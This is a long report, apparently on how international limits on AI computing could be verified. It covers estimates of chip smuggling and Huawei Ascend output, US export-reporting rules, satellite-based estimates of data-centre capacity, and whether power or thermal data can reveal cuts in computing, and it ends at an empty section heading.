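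Earlier estimates were lower. Grunewald and Fist, writing for CNAS, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk analyst Aqib Zakaria estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The ranges overlap, but this adds little confidence because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed the CNAS assumptions about sellers. Smuggling alone would leave anyone checking a limit on China's stock of chips with an uncertainty of more than a million H100-equivalents, and neither customs data nor company accounts would reduce it much.

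### What American exporters now have to report

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 gives the US government far better data than customs offices publish. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Recipients with headquarters or a parent company in the United States are exempt, but only if the exporter files monthly reports.

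National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists what the exporter must report:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parent companies
- the final destination and any further end users
- the export-control classification, product name and stock number
- the quantity and the transaction date
- the chip's total processing performance (TPP), the measure of computing speed in US export rules

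Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that exporters file the reports with the bureau. They are due on the first working day of the following month. The reports give the quantity and TPP for each transaction, so officials can calculate the capacity shipped without guessing prices or the mix of chip models. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800.

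These reports cover only shipments to American companies in five countries. Exporters selling to other buyers there have to apply for licences, and the applications also give the bureau information. The reporting duty doesn't apply to chips that stay in the United States or go to Europe or Japan. Researchers and foreign governments can see the reports only if the bureau shares them, so a Chinese observer checking an American limit would gain nothing from them directly.

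The rule also requires a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP, roughly 760 H100s. Exporters must find out how the data centre checks its customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this control excludes HBM sold separately. The control also excludes computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, provided the supplier files details with the bureau. ChinaTalk warns that a loose reading of this exception could exempt a great deal of computing.

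Licence applications can reveal demand before any chips are shipped. According to ChinaTalk, a disclosure by the House of Representatives on 19 November showed that ByteDance and Alibaba had applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. The bureau returned the applications without acting on them, so these plans would not appear in customs data.

### How many Ascends did Huawei make in 2025?

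Export records don't cover the chips Huawei makes in China, and estimates of output during 2025 differed by a factor of four. In June, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that China could make only about 200,000 advanced chips. TrendForce's *Huawei Advances, but U.S. Reportedly States China’s Advanced Chip Output Limited* (2025) compares this with a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei would deliver more than 800,000 Ascends that year. McGuire's *China’s AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025) cites people familiar with Huawei's plans who expected 300,000 to 400,000.

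| Source of the estimate | Figure for 2025 | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Lutnick, June 2025 | About 200,000 | Advanced chips that China could make |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans, cited by McGuire | 300,000 to 400,000 | AI chips that Huawei planned to produce |
| Wall Street Journal, cited by TrendForce | More than 800,000 | Ascends due for delivery |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 | Finished Ascends, including those with foreign parts |
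| Epoch AI, 2026 | 800,000 | Finished Ascends, estimated afterwards |

Part of the confusion comes from counting dies as chips. An Ascend 910B contains one large logic die and a 910C contains two. Patel and colleagues' 805,000 chips include 653,000 910Cs and so contain about 1.46 million dies. Reading the die count as a chip count would inflate Huawei's output by 80 per cent. McGuire attributes to SemiAnalysis an estimate for 2025 of up to 1.5 million dies but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips. The die figure is consistent with the 1.46 million above, but the chip figure is far below SemiAnalysis's published 805,000 and close to its forecast for 2026, so McGuire may have mixed up the years or used an older estimate.

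Estimates of capacity vary even more than estimates of shipments. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity for its most advanced processes at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, but SMIC also uses those lines for phone processors. A wafer has room for about 80 Ascend 910 dies. If SMIC gave Huawei's AI chips 5 per cent of that capacity and 20 per cent of the dies worked, it would produce about 430,000 working dies a year. At 20 per cent of capacity and with half the dies working, the total would be 4.3 million. Outsiders know neither percentage well, so even with a perfect count of SMIC's machines, their estimates of output would span a tenfold range.

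The biggest complication is that Huawei didn't need new dies from SMIC for every Ascend it sold. It had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC through an intermediary, in violation of US export controls. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs. Those and the 2025 chips would have needed roughly 2 to 2.2 million dies. Even if a fifth of the packages failed, as Epoch AI assumes, the TSMC stockpile could have supplied every Ascend in both years.

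Patel and colleagues say SMIC made some of the dies, but the number of finished Ascends doesn't show how many. McGuire considers it possible that TSMC made the dies for nearly all the 910Bs and 910Cs, and a teardown cited by Epoch AI found TSMC dies and South Korean memory in a 910C. Lutnick's figure could therefore be roughly right for chips made wholly in China, while 800,000 was right for chips delivered. Patel and colleagues disagree, arguing that SMIC needed only a small share of its capacity to make more than a million dies a year. TrendForce's account mentions phone processors, but Lutnick's figure can't have included them because Huawei sells tens of millions of phones.

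On present evidence, the Wall Street Journal and SemiAnalysis came closest for 2025. Epoch AI's later estimate of 800,000 almost matches theirs, but it isn't an independent check because it uses some of the same information about stockpiles. McGuire had treated 800,000 as a very aggressive assumption that was double the highest public estimate, but two published estimates were already that high.

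These estimates are a poor basis for detecting a change in output. If Huawei had halved its production to 400,000, its output would have matched the plans McGuire cites. Lutnick's estimate would have placed Huawei well within an agreed limit of 400,000 even if it had made 800,000.

### The fall that SemiAnalysis forecast for 2026

Patel and colleagues expected a memory shortage to reduce Huawei's chip output in 2026. China had stockpiled 13 million foreign HBM stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks each, and they thought that supply would run out around the end of 2025. They expected CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, which would limit Huawei to 250,000 to 300,000 chips unless it smuggled in more stacks.

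Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei itself expected to ship that number. Both figures are still forecasts. Epoch AI divides its total by source of memory:

| Chip | Memory | Estimated units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese, instead of HBM | 750,000 |
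| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM left from 2024 or freed by smuggling in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

SemiAnalysis seems to have been right about Chinese HBM. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips using Chinese HBM is slightly below SemiAnalysis's forecast, and the 750,000 chips with any kind of HBM would be a little below the 2025 total. But Huawei had more foreign memory left than SemiAnalysis expected, and it designed the 950PR to work without HBM. Patel and colleagues had judged slower memory unsuitable for leading language models, but Huawei uses it in the 950PR for the stage of answering a query that depends least on memory speed. A ceiling on chip output calculated from the supply of one scarce part therefore doesn't hold if chips can be designed without that part.

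Counting chips also overstates growth in computing capacity. Epoch AI converts the 1.5 million units into 880,000 H100-equivalents, which works out to about 0.8 per 910C and 0.5 per 950. If a 910B is counted as half a 910C, SemiAnalysis's mix for 2025 comes to roughly 575,000 H100-equivalents. Capacity would then rise by about half while the number of chips nearly doubled.

For 2026, McGuire projected 1 million chips in his middle case and 2 million in his aggressive one. Epoch AI's estimate is halfway between the two. The Journal's figure is the closest to Epoch AI's, but it came from Huawei's own expectations.

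### Adding up China's computing capacity

Estimates of China's total capacity combine uncertain figures for domestic production, legal imports, smuggled chips and computing rented abroad. Epoch AI's smuggling study implies a stock of about 2 million H100-equivalents inside China at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk estimates that rented computing in November 2026 was equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s, which was a fifth of China's supply and a third of the supply suitable for training the most advanced models. That implies a total of around 6 million. Eleven months of growth and the inclusion of rented chips explain some of the difference from Epoch AI's figure, but the models may also use different estimates of what China already had.

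In April ChinaTalk had estimated the rented share at more than a third. The new, lower figure came from a new model and does not mean that Chinese companies were renting less. Rented capacity grew during those months. By ChinaTalk's count of Epoch AI's data, sites with probable Chinese tenants in Johor, Malaysia, and on the Indonesian island of Batam added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October.

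## What can satellite images show about data centres and chip factories?

The rented data centres in Johor and Batam are large buildings with much of their cooling equipment outdoors, so anyone who buys a satellite image can see them. Epoch AI compiles a database of such sites from satellite images, building permits, news reports and company statements. Optical satellites, which record visible and near-infrared light, can't photograph the chips indoors, so analysts have to estimate computing capacity from the equipment outside.

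### What an analyst can see at each resolution

The European Space Agency provides free images from its Sentinel-2 satellites at a resolution of 10 metres, meaning that each pixel covers ground 10 metres wide. A data hall 200 metres long spans 20 pixels, which is enough to follow land clearing and see when the roof goes on. Epoch AI has used these images to measure the land area of three large campuses. But a cooling fan 5.5 metres across is only about half a pixel wide, so the fans are too small to count individually.

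An analyst needs a resolution of at least 50 centimetres to identify a data centre's separate features, according to *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a Washington research organisation. At that resolution, the 5.5-metre fan is 11 pixels wide. Some cooling units have much smaller fans, which are usually distinct only at 30 centimetres or better. A one-metre fan would be two pixels wide at 50 centimetres and just over three at 30.

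High-resolution images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, and cloud cover can delay them, so analysts often work from only a few. Epoch AI's page on Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, for example, lists five, the latest from 13 May 2026.

Epoch AI looks for three marks that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory:

- **Cooling equipment:** rectangular units with fans on top, around the building or on its roof
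- **Backup generators:** rows of plain rectangular boxes beside the building, sometimes with exhaust stacks
- **A substation:** in the United States, usually a grey slab with electrical equipment and cables on it

A building of the same size with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. The substation is a less dependable sign abroad, because Chinese and Emirati operators often put theirs inside a building, but the power lines should still be visible. Scher and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, note that public images already show the lines that feed aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which need about as much power as a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips. They think it unlikely that any large data centre currently relies on buried lines.

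Many data centres without AI chips have the same three features. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) cites an estimate that more than 80 per cent of data centre power went to work other than AI. Heavier cooling might reveal an AI site, but Scher and Thiergart expect a government could disguise the difference fairly easily.

Epoch AI usually knows roughly where to look before it checks satellite images. After press reports of Amazon data centres in Mississippi, its researchers searched Madison County, found a large area of newly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they matched an Amazon site in Indiana. FAS doubts that optical images are well suited to finding data centres without such a lead.

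Automated searches might do better. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that an image classifier built by Joshua Clymer recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts (MW) in its sample but missed all four below that size. Cooling towers are economic only above about 5 to 10 MW, and few small buildings have them, so a small building with a row of towers stands out. The classifier's usefulness for searching a whole country would also depend on how often it mistook ordinary buildings for data centres.

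### From counted fans to a number of chips

Almost all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, and the cooling equipment has to remove it. Epoch AI therefore starts by estimating how much heat each cooling unit can remove. It compared the specifications of hundreds of products and found that a unit's capacity depends closely on its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it takes up. The rest is arithmetic:

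- IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
- total facility power = IT power × peak PUE
- number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)
- H100-equivalents = number of chips × operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10^15)

IT power is the power available to the computing equipment. The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the whole site's power capacity divided by its IT power. Epoch AI usually assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others. The server and IT overheads cover ordinary processors, memory and networking, and multiply the power per chip by 1.74 for chips not made by Nvidia. The last formula divides by an H100's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

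One building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans. The model estimates their combined capacity at 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. Epoch AI could check this estimate against a permit that listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute. The industry usually counts three gallons a minute as 4,396 watts of cooling, so that flow corresponds to 211.7 MW, which is within 1 per cent of the model's estimate.

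If the cooling overhead is 1.1, the building could support about 191 MW of IT equipment. A chip that draws 1,000 watts would need 1,740 watts with its overheads, so the building could run about 110,000 of them. At 500 watts per chip, it could run about 220,000.

Photographs of a data centre's roof can't show which chips are inside. Unless it has better information, Epoch AI infers the chip type from who owns the data centre and what chips that owner was buying about a quarter earlier. Many of its chip counts therefore depend partly on Nvidia's or Broadcom's accounts, although its power estimates don't.

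The choice of chip makes a large difference. Epoch AI's current figures for four of the largest sites, and its figures for Omaha, give the following ratios of computing capacity to power:

| Data centre and owner | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 790 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle) | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
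| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 636 MW | 769,000 | 1,210 |
| Omaha (Google) | 237 MW | 199,000 | 840 |
| Omaha, projected for late 2028 | 395 MW | 904,000 | 2,290 |

New Carlisle has the most power but only the third-largest computing capacity. At Omaha, power is due to rise by two-thirds while computing capacity grows four and a half times, because Google's newer chips do more work per watt. A company could also increase computing capacity by replacing old chips in an existing hall, without adding any fans.

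### How far off the estimates are

According to manufacturers' specifications, a cooling unit's real capacity could be double or half what Epoch AI's model estimates, depending on how the operator runs it. In practice, Epoch AI has found smaller errors. In the two cases where it learned the true cooling capacity, the model was almost exactly right. Where it had some other reference, such as a known number of chips, the model's estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of the reference value. But Epoch AI had used these same references to help tune the model, which partly explains the close fit.

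An analysis by Epoch AI suggests that 80 per cent of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the estimate for a site is 300 MW, the true figure will usually be between about 215 and 420 MW.

Additional sources can narrow the range of power estimates. Epoch AI had six estimates of total power per building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, some from direct reports and others from its cooling and chip models. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

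The largest known mistake came from misidentifying equipment. Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers, which remove far more heat for their size, so the model returned an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts (GW). The researchers noticed the error because that was absurdly high for a building of that size. A mix-up that only doubled the estimate might have been harder to spot.

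Some buildings don't fit the model, such as Amazon's standard data centre, which has no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips draw more power in the same space.

If the errors at different sites were independent, they would mostly cancel out in a total. For 96 sites of equal size, the error in the total would be about 3 per cent. But a wrong assumption about overheads or chip types would skew the estimates for many sites in the same direction, and adding more sites wouldn't remove that error.

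Growth at a single site is easier to measure than its absolute capacity. If the owner of 40 identical chillers adds ten more, cooling capacity has risen by a quarter, whatever the capacity of each chiller. Reductions are harder to detect, because an owner who took out half the chips would have little reason to remove the chillers, and the building would look the same from above. The cooling plant indicates roughly how much computing a site can support, but average power use is typically only 60 to 80 per cent of capacity, according to Epoch AI. A cut in use is more likely to show up in heat and electricity data.

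### Construction at Ajman and turbines at Colossus

FAS compared images of two sites with their owners' announcements and permits. The study's author had worked on Epoch AI's database, so the study isn't an independent test of the cooling model, but these comparisons don't rely on that model.

The company Khazna planned a data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, with 20 halls of 5 MW each. It announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground. A free Sentinel-2 image from the previous day shows the outline of the site and a dark strip of disturbed earth, so the announcement was accurate.

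On 21 April 2025, Khazna said that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations and bare ground across much of the eastern part, and FAS concludes that the claim could not have been true. The visible steelwork was only nearing completion in August. The study acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna's schedule had also been optimistic. The company first promised a working data centre by the third quarter of 2025, then said the initial phase would end in December 2026.

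Khazna had an ordinary commercial reason to exaggerate its progress. Under a limit, an observer would worry more about a company that falsely claimed to have stopped building. A similar sequence of images should reveal that too, if the observer knows about the site.

Construction also gives early warning, because the largest sites take between one and 3.6 years to go from the start of building to 1 GW of total power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Completion dates are harder to forecast. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected five American sites to reach 1 GW by July 2026. Based on its current figures, New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Abilene appear to have done so. Microsoft's site near Atlanta, which Epoch AI had called borderline, seems to be below 1 GW. Meta's Prometheus in Ohio is not in the current top five, the smallest of which has 473 MW of IT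 power.

Epoch AI notes that Microsoft paused construction of the second phase of its Wisconsin site in January 2025. A satellite image could confirm such a pause but would not show the reason for it.

The second FAS case, xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, comes closer to checking a legal limit. In 2024 xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines. In spring 2025 a local campaign photographed 35 turbines on the site from an aircraft. After public complaints xAI began to dismantle the extra ones, and by July it had approval for 15 permanent turbines. A satellite image from 19 October shows 12 turbines.

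This worked because the permit limited the number of turbines, and they stood in the open where anyone overhead could count them. FAS believes a satellite image would have worked as well as the flight. A limit on generating equipment might be enforceable this way, but checking a limit on chips would require the whole chain of estimates. For the same site, FAS gives a range of about 200 to 500 MW from Epoch AI's method, compared with a published expected capacity of 300 MW. An inspector checking a 300 MW limit could not have told from that range whether xAI was a third under it or two-thirds over.

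FAS got a better estimate from the substations. Memphis's public utility had marked one of them on a satellite image as a 150 MW facility. A third substation was roughly the same size, so FAS inferred another 150 MW, which the utility's own statements supported. FAS could not have made this inference from the image without the utility's label.

### Heim and Pilz's objection

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who research the role of computing power in AI policy, argued in late 2024 that satellite images were of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to FAS's summary of their argument, it is difficult to tell from images how many chips a site has, what type they are and how much electricity they use.

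FAS agrees that optical images can't show processors or other indoor equipment, but says they still allow an independent check on visible infrastructure and construction progress, and support broad estimates of capacity. It also suggests photographing a hall before the roof goes on, when the foundations may show how many rows of racks the owner plans to install.

The reply mostly defends a more modest use than the one Heim and Pilz criticised. Epoch AI's model has since weakened their point about power, at least for a site's maximum. Their point about chip type still holds, and so does much of their point about quantity, because estimating the number of chips from a site's power requires knowing their type. Satellites would therefore be a good way to check a government limit on the megawatts of data centre capacity a company could build, but a poor way to check a limit on chips or H100-equivalents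 unless someone also knew which chips the company had bought.

FAS recommends satellite images as one of several layers of verification. Wasil and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, already uses them to check governments' statements and plan inspections.

### What 46 per cent coverage means for a limit on the total

Epoch AI's database covered 13 American sites when it launched in November 2025, with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 15 per cent of the capacity delivered by then. It now covers 96 sites with 15.1 GW of IT power. Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that these sites held 46 per cent of the AI computing capacity in use worldwide, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent.

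Suppose the listed sites held 20 million H100-equivalents. At 46 per cent coverage, the world total would be about 43 million, but the range in the coverage estimate allows anything from 25 to 67 million, so an observer could not tell whether the world was above or below a limit of 40 million. Epoch AI calculates the 46 per cent by comparing the listed sites with its estimate of world chip sales, so a government that distrusted the sales figures could not use the coverage figure to check them.

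The images provide a minimum estimate of the world's total computing capacity. If the listed sites alone exceeded a world limit by more than the likely error, somebody would have broken it. Even if they came to less than the limit, unlisted capacity could still push the total over.

Cuts would be just as hard to confirm. A 10 per cent cut in capacity at every listed site would lower the world total by only 4.6 per cent, and 8.5 per cent growth at the other sites would offset it. If the database covered only 30 per cent of capacity, 4.3 per cent growth elsewhere would offset the cut.

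Most of the unlisted capacity is probably not secret. Epoch AI prioritises large sites, focuses on the United States and mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to an owner, but has not located the buildings that house many of them. More staff and images would increase coverage. The many data centres below 100 MW would be the hardest to add, because they are less likely to attract press reports and may occupy ordinary commercial buildings.

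### Chip factories under construction

Satellite images of chip factories have mostly shown construction progress. The Financial Times used pictures from the satellite company Planet Labs to show three new plants in Guanlan, a district of Shenzhen. heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer* reproduces images from 2022, when construction began, and April 2025, by which time a huge complex stood there. TrendForce, which also summarised the newspaper's report, noted how quickly two of the factories had taken shape.

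The claim that Huawei ran one of the plants came from people close to the manufacturers and from visits to the area. According to those sources, Huawei would make phone processors and Ascend AI chips there, while the equipment maker SiCarrier and the memory company SwaySure ran the other two. But DIGITIMES's sources thought that a plant the Financial Times had attributed to Huawei was more likely SwaySure's. If they are right, a building that looked like new capacity for AI processors may have been a memory factory.

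A finished building may also stand idle for a long time. The newspaper's May 2025 article, as quoted in the forum thread *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, said that Huawei's plant was a few months from completion but that production would take at least another year, because the company wanted to use mostly Chinese equipment that was still being tested. That implies about four years between the start of construction and the first chips. An observer checking a ban on new factories would have plenty of time to notice one, but could easily misjudge when it began production.

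Weapons analysts face the same problem with military factories. OODA Loop's *Satellite images, maps and records reveal huge surge in China’s missile production* summarises a CNN study of 136 Chinese sites linked to missile production or to the rocket force. More than 60 per cent of the sites had expanded, adding over 2 million square metres of floor space in total between early 2020 and late 2025. Floor space limits a factory's output but does not show how many missiles it actually makes. In *Deep in China’s Mountains, a Nuclear Revival Takes Shape* (2026), Hui Zhang, a physicist at Harvard, said much the same about a Chinese nuclear weapons complex, noting that images showed the plant growing but not the number of warheads.

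### Judging a factory's activity from space

Researchers have had more success with industries that burn fuel. Cement makers, for instance, heat limestone in very hot kilns. Voulgaris (2025) observes in *FusionNet* that optical images can locate a cement plant but are less effective at showing whether it is operating, and therefore adds thermal data. *Detection of Illegal Kiln Activity During SMOG Period* (2023) combines surface temperatures with gas readings to look for working brick kilns. Each gas reading covers a square of 7 by 7 kilometres, which could include many factories.

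Smoke is visible in ordinary satellite images. *Characterization of Industrial Smoke Plumes from Remote Sensing Data* (2020) collected all the 2019 Sentinel-2 images of 624 sites in a European pollution register and trained a model to recognise plumes in them. The images included infrared bands, in which smoke and water vapour stand out better than in visible light. A plume is good evidence that a plant was operating when the satellite passed over, but its absence may only mean that the plant was running cleanly.

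Climate TRACE, a group that estimates greenhouse gas emissions from individual sites, also estimates how active a plant is. According to *Closing Gaps in Emissions Monitoring with Climate TRACE* (2025), the group's researchers find a visible signal that varies with activity, such as the vapour plume from a power station, and train a model on plants whose activity they know from measurements or reports. They can then apply the model to plants whose activity is unreported.

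No published study appears to have estimated a chip factory's output from optical images. A chip factory has no kiln to observe, and if SMIC halved its production of Ascend dies and used the freed wafers for phone processors, its buildings, car parks and any vapour from its cooling towers could look the same. Researchers would also need output figures for individual factories to train a model. TSMC publishes its revenue by process node, not its output by factory, and Huawei's output is itself only estimated.

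## Can electricity and heat data show that computing has been cut back?

To judge how much computing a data centre is doing, an observer needs to know how much electricity it uses or how much heat it gives off. The two are nearly equal, so either would do, but neither converts directly into an amount of computing.

### How power relates to computing

*Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) analysed measurements from servers with eight H100s each. An idle server drew 1.8 kilowatts (kW). A stress test that kept every processor busy raised this to 8.4 kW, and the heaviest training runs averaged about 7.8 kW. No run averaged close to the manufacturer's rating of 10.2 kW.

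An idle server therefore still draws more than a fifth of its measured maximum power, and its draw doesn't rise in proportion to its work. In one run, the GPUs spent much of their time waiting for data and averaged only 36 per cent utilisation, yet the server drew 4.6 kW, well over half the power used in the heaviest runs.

Data centres also use power for cooling and other overheads, and the PUE falls in cool weather because the chillers need less power. A site with 80 MW of IT load would draw 100 MW on a hot day with a PUE of 1.25 and 92 MW on a cold day with a PUE of 1.15, while doing the same amount of computing.

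### A 100 MW site whose draw falls by a quarter

Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, measured the power draw of H100 servers at a US national laboratory and used the results to simulate a year at a 10 MW data centre. The simulated site drew an average of 2.38 MW with 20 per cent of its servers in use and 5.91 MW with 80 per cent in use. Between those levels, the average rose almost linearly, by about 0.59 MW for each additional tenth of the servers in use. Idle power accounts for about 1.2 MW.

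Suppose a larger site with the same proportions draws 100 MW when 80 per cent of its servers are busy. If its draw falls to 75 MW because jobs have stopped, about 55 per cent of the servers are still busy. Computing has fallen by 31 per cent and power by only 25 per cent, because idle servers still draw power.

The operator could also have kept every server busy and capped the power of each chip. The resulting loss of computing depends on the work. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) tested H100s and H200s on matrix arithmetic, the main kind of calculation in training. Between 500 and 700 watts, each extra 100 watts improved performance by only about 10 per cent, so lowering the cap from 700 to 500 watts would reduce chip power by 29 per cent and performance by about 17 per cent.

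*Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) found a much worse trade-off on Nvidia's Blackwell chips when they processed one reasoning request at a time. Lowering the power cap from 400 to 300 watts cut output by a factor of 3.1 and multiplied the energy used per token (a short piece of text) by 2.5. The system's power therefore fell by only about 19 per cent, while its output fell by 68 per cent.

| What happened at the site | Change in computing |
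|---|---|
| Jobs stopped, but idle servers stayed on | Down 31% |
| The operator switched off a quarter of the site completely | Down 25% |
| The operator capped the power of the chips | Down by anything from about a sixth to two-thirds, depending on the work |
| New chips replaced half the old ones, using half the power and doing twice the work per watt | None |
| On-site generators took over 25 MW of the load | None |
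| Cooler weather lowered the PUE from 1.25 to 1.15 | None, but this explains only 8 of the 25 MW |

The fall might also be temporary. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026) explains that training software regularly saves checkpoints, copies of the model's progress, so operators can pause a run and resume it later. Some operators may do this to help the grid. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that cut the power of a 256-GPU cluster in Phoenix, Arizona, by 25 per cent for three hours during peak demand. Every job stayed within its agreed performance limits, which allowed the most flexible jobs to lose up to half their speed. Most of the researchers work for Emerald AI, which developed the software used in the trial.

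An observer can rule out some of these causes by waiting. A response to peak demand lasts hours, and a repair might last weeks. Waiting also averages out ordinary variation, which was large in the simulation by Vercellino and colleagues. Even with 80 per cent of servers busy on average, the standard deviation of the site's power was 30 per cent of its mean, so a 25 per cent drop lasting one day would have been unremarkable. Their simulated site ran many small jobs for different users, and a data centre devoted to one long training run would probably be steadier. Waiting can't rule out new chips or on-site generators, however, because those changes last.

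### Who measures the power, and how often

The public can see only a little of the data that would be useful:

- **Grid operators** commonly publish demand every hour or every few minutes, but for whole regions. If a region draws 20 GW, a 25 MW fall at one site is about 0.1 per cent of the total, which a passing cloud bank or a slightly cooler afternoon could easily hide.
- **Utilities** meter large customers individually, often every 15 minutes. These readings would show the fall clearly, but utilities normally keep them confidential, and Vercellino and colleagues note that the biggest cloud companies rarely disclose their loads.
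- **On-site gas turbines** don't appear in grid demand at all. FAS describes how to recognise them in satellite images by their round exhaust stacks, but an image can't show how much electricity they produced between satellite passes.
- **Thermal satellites** record surface temperature. The two Landsat satellites now in service together pass over most places about every eight days, and clouds spoil some of the images.
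- **Grid sensors** can record voltage and frequency many times a second. They pick up disturbances, including some that data centres cause, but they don't measure any particular site's consumption.

A large enough change shows up in regional data. In 2024, about 1.5 GW of data centre load in Virginia dropped off the grid within 82 seconds after a fault on a power line. The drop was obvious to grid operators, but it happened because automatic switches disconnected the data centres to protect their equipment, not because computing was cut back. The servers could have kept running on backup power.

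A government can order its own utilities to hand over meter readings, which gives it an advantage over a foreign observer or a private researcher. It would have to negotiate for another country's readings or steal them.

### What thermal images have shown so far

SatVu, a British company that sells thermal satellite images, makes the strongest claims for this method. Its *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (January 2026) says that images at 3.5-metre resolution show which substations and cooling units are under load, and can reveal that a data centre has started operating days or weeks before its owner announces it. It also promises round-the-clock oversight in any weather.

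SatVu had no working satellite when it published that. Its first, HotSat-1, failed in December 2023, according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*. Its replacement, HotSat-2, launched on 30 March 2026, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Satellite* listing. A single satellite in low orbit can't watch a site continuously, and thermal cameras can't see through thick cloud. Payload, a space industry news site, reports that SatVu plans to have more than ten satellites within two to three years, which would shorten the gaps between observations.

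SatVu's showcase image shows which equipment was hot at one moment at a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, probably in 2023. To show that temperature tracks load, the company would need a series of images and the site's meter readings for the same times. Its article includes no such comparison and no error rate.

HotSat-2 has since provided a more persuasive example, though not at a data centre. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) reports that the satellite photographed activity at Cuba's Hermanos Díaz refinery on 25 April, two days before the government announced the first products refined there from domestic crude. This suggests that thermal images can show a plant starting up. But SatVu chose which example to publish, and refineries contain furnaces, while data centres release their heat through cooling equipment that is only moderately warm.

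The best independent measurement comes from Uruguay. The Pulitzer Center published an analysis by the outlet Amenaza Roboto of a 12 MW data centre in the town of Pando, based on more than 32,000 Landsat temperature readings over 25 years. The journalists compared the site before and after the data centre opened, using two nearby industrial buildings as controls. The site warmed by 2.1°C relative to its surroundings. Most of that came from replacing vegetation with a building and tarmac, and the servers and their cooling accounted for only 0.32°C in the journalists' model.

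If that effect is proportional to power, cutting the load by a quarter would cool the site by 0.08°C. Amenaza Roboto needed years of readings from before and after the site opened to isolate an effect four times as large. Even the 0.32°C is uncertain, because the building and the servers were added at the same time and the model's estimate for the servers may include some warming from the roof. The effect should be easier to measure at a site of several hundred megawatts. Google is also finishing a site of about 64 MW only 11 kilometres away, which would make a useful test.

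A much more widely reported study, led from the University of Cambridge, seems to show a stronger signal but is poor evidence that satellites can measure how hard a data centre is working. It found that land around more than 6,000 data centres had warmed by about 2°C on average, with effects up to 10 kilometres away (Fortune, 2026). Judge (2026), in *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect*, objects that roofs and car parks alone could account for the warming, and that most of the sites had a capacity of only about 10 to 20 MW. Arithmetic supports him, since 20 MW spread over a circle with a radius of 10 kilometres comes to 0.06 watts per square metre, while sunlight supplies about 200.

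Thermal images can probably show whether a very large site is running or shut down, but nobody has published evidence that they can measure a partial cut. On-site generation would make a partial cut even harder to measure. A gas turbine with an efficiency of 35 per cent releases about 46 MW of waste heat for every 25 MW of electricity, so a site that switched from the grid to its own turbines would look hotter without doing any more computing.

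### Can power data separate training from serving users?

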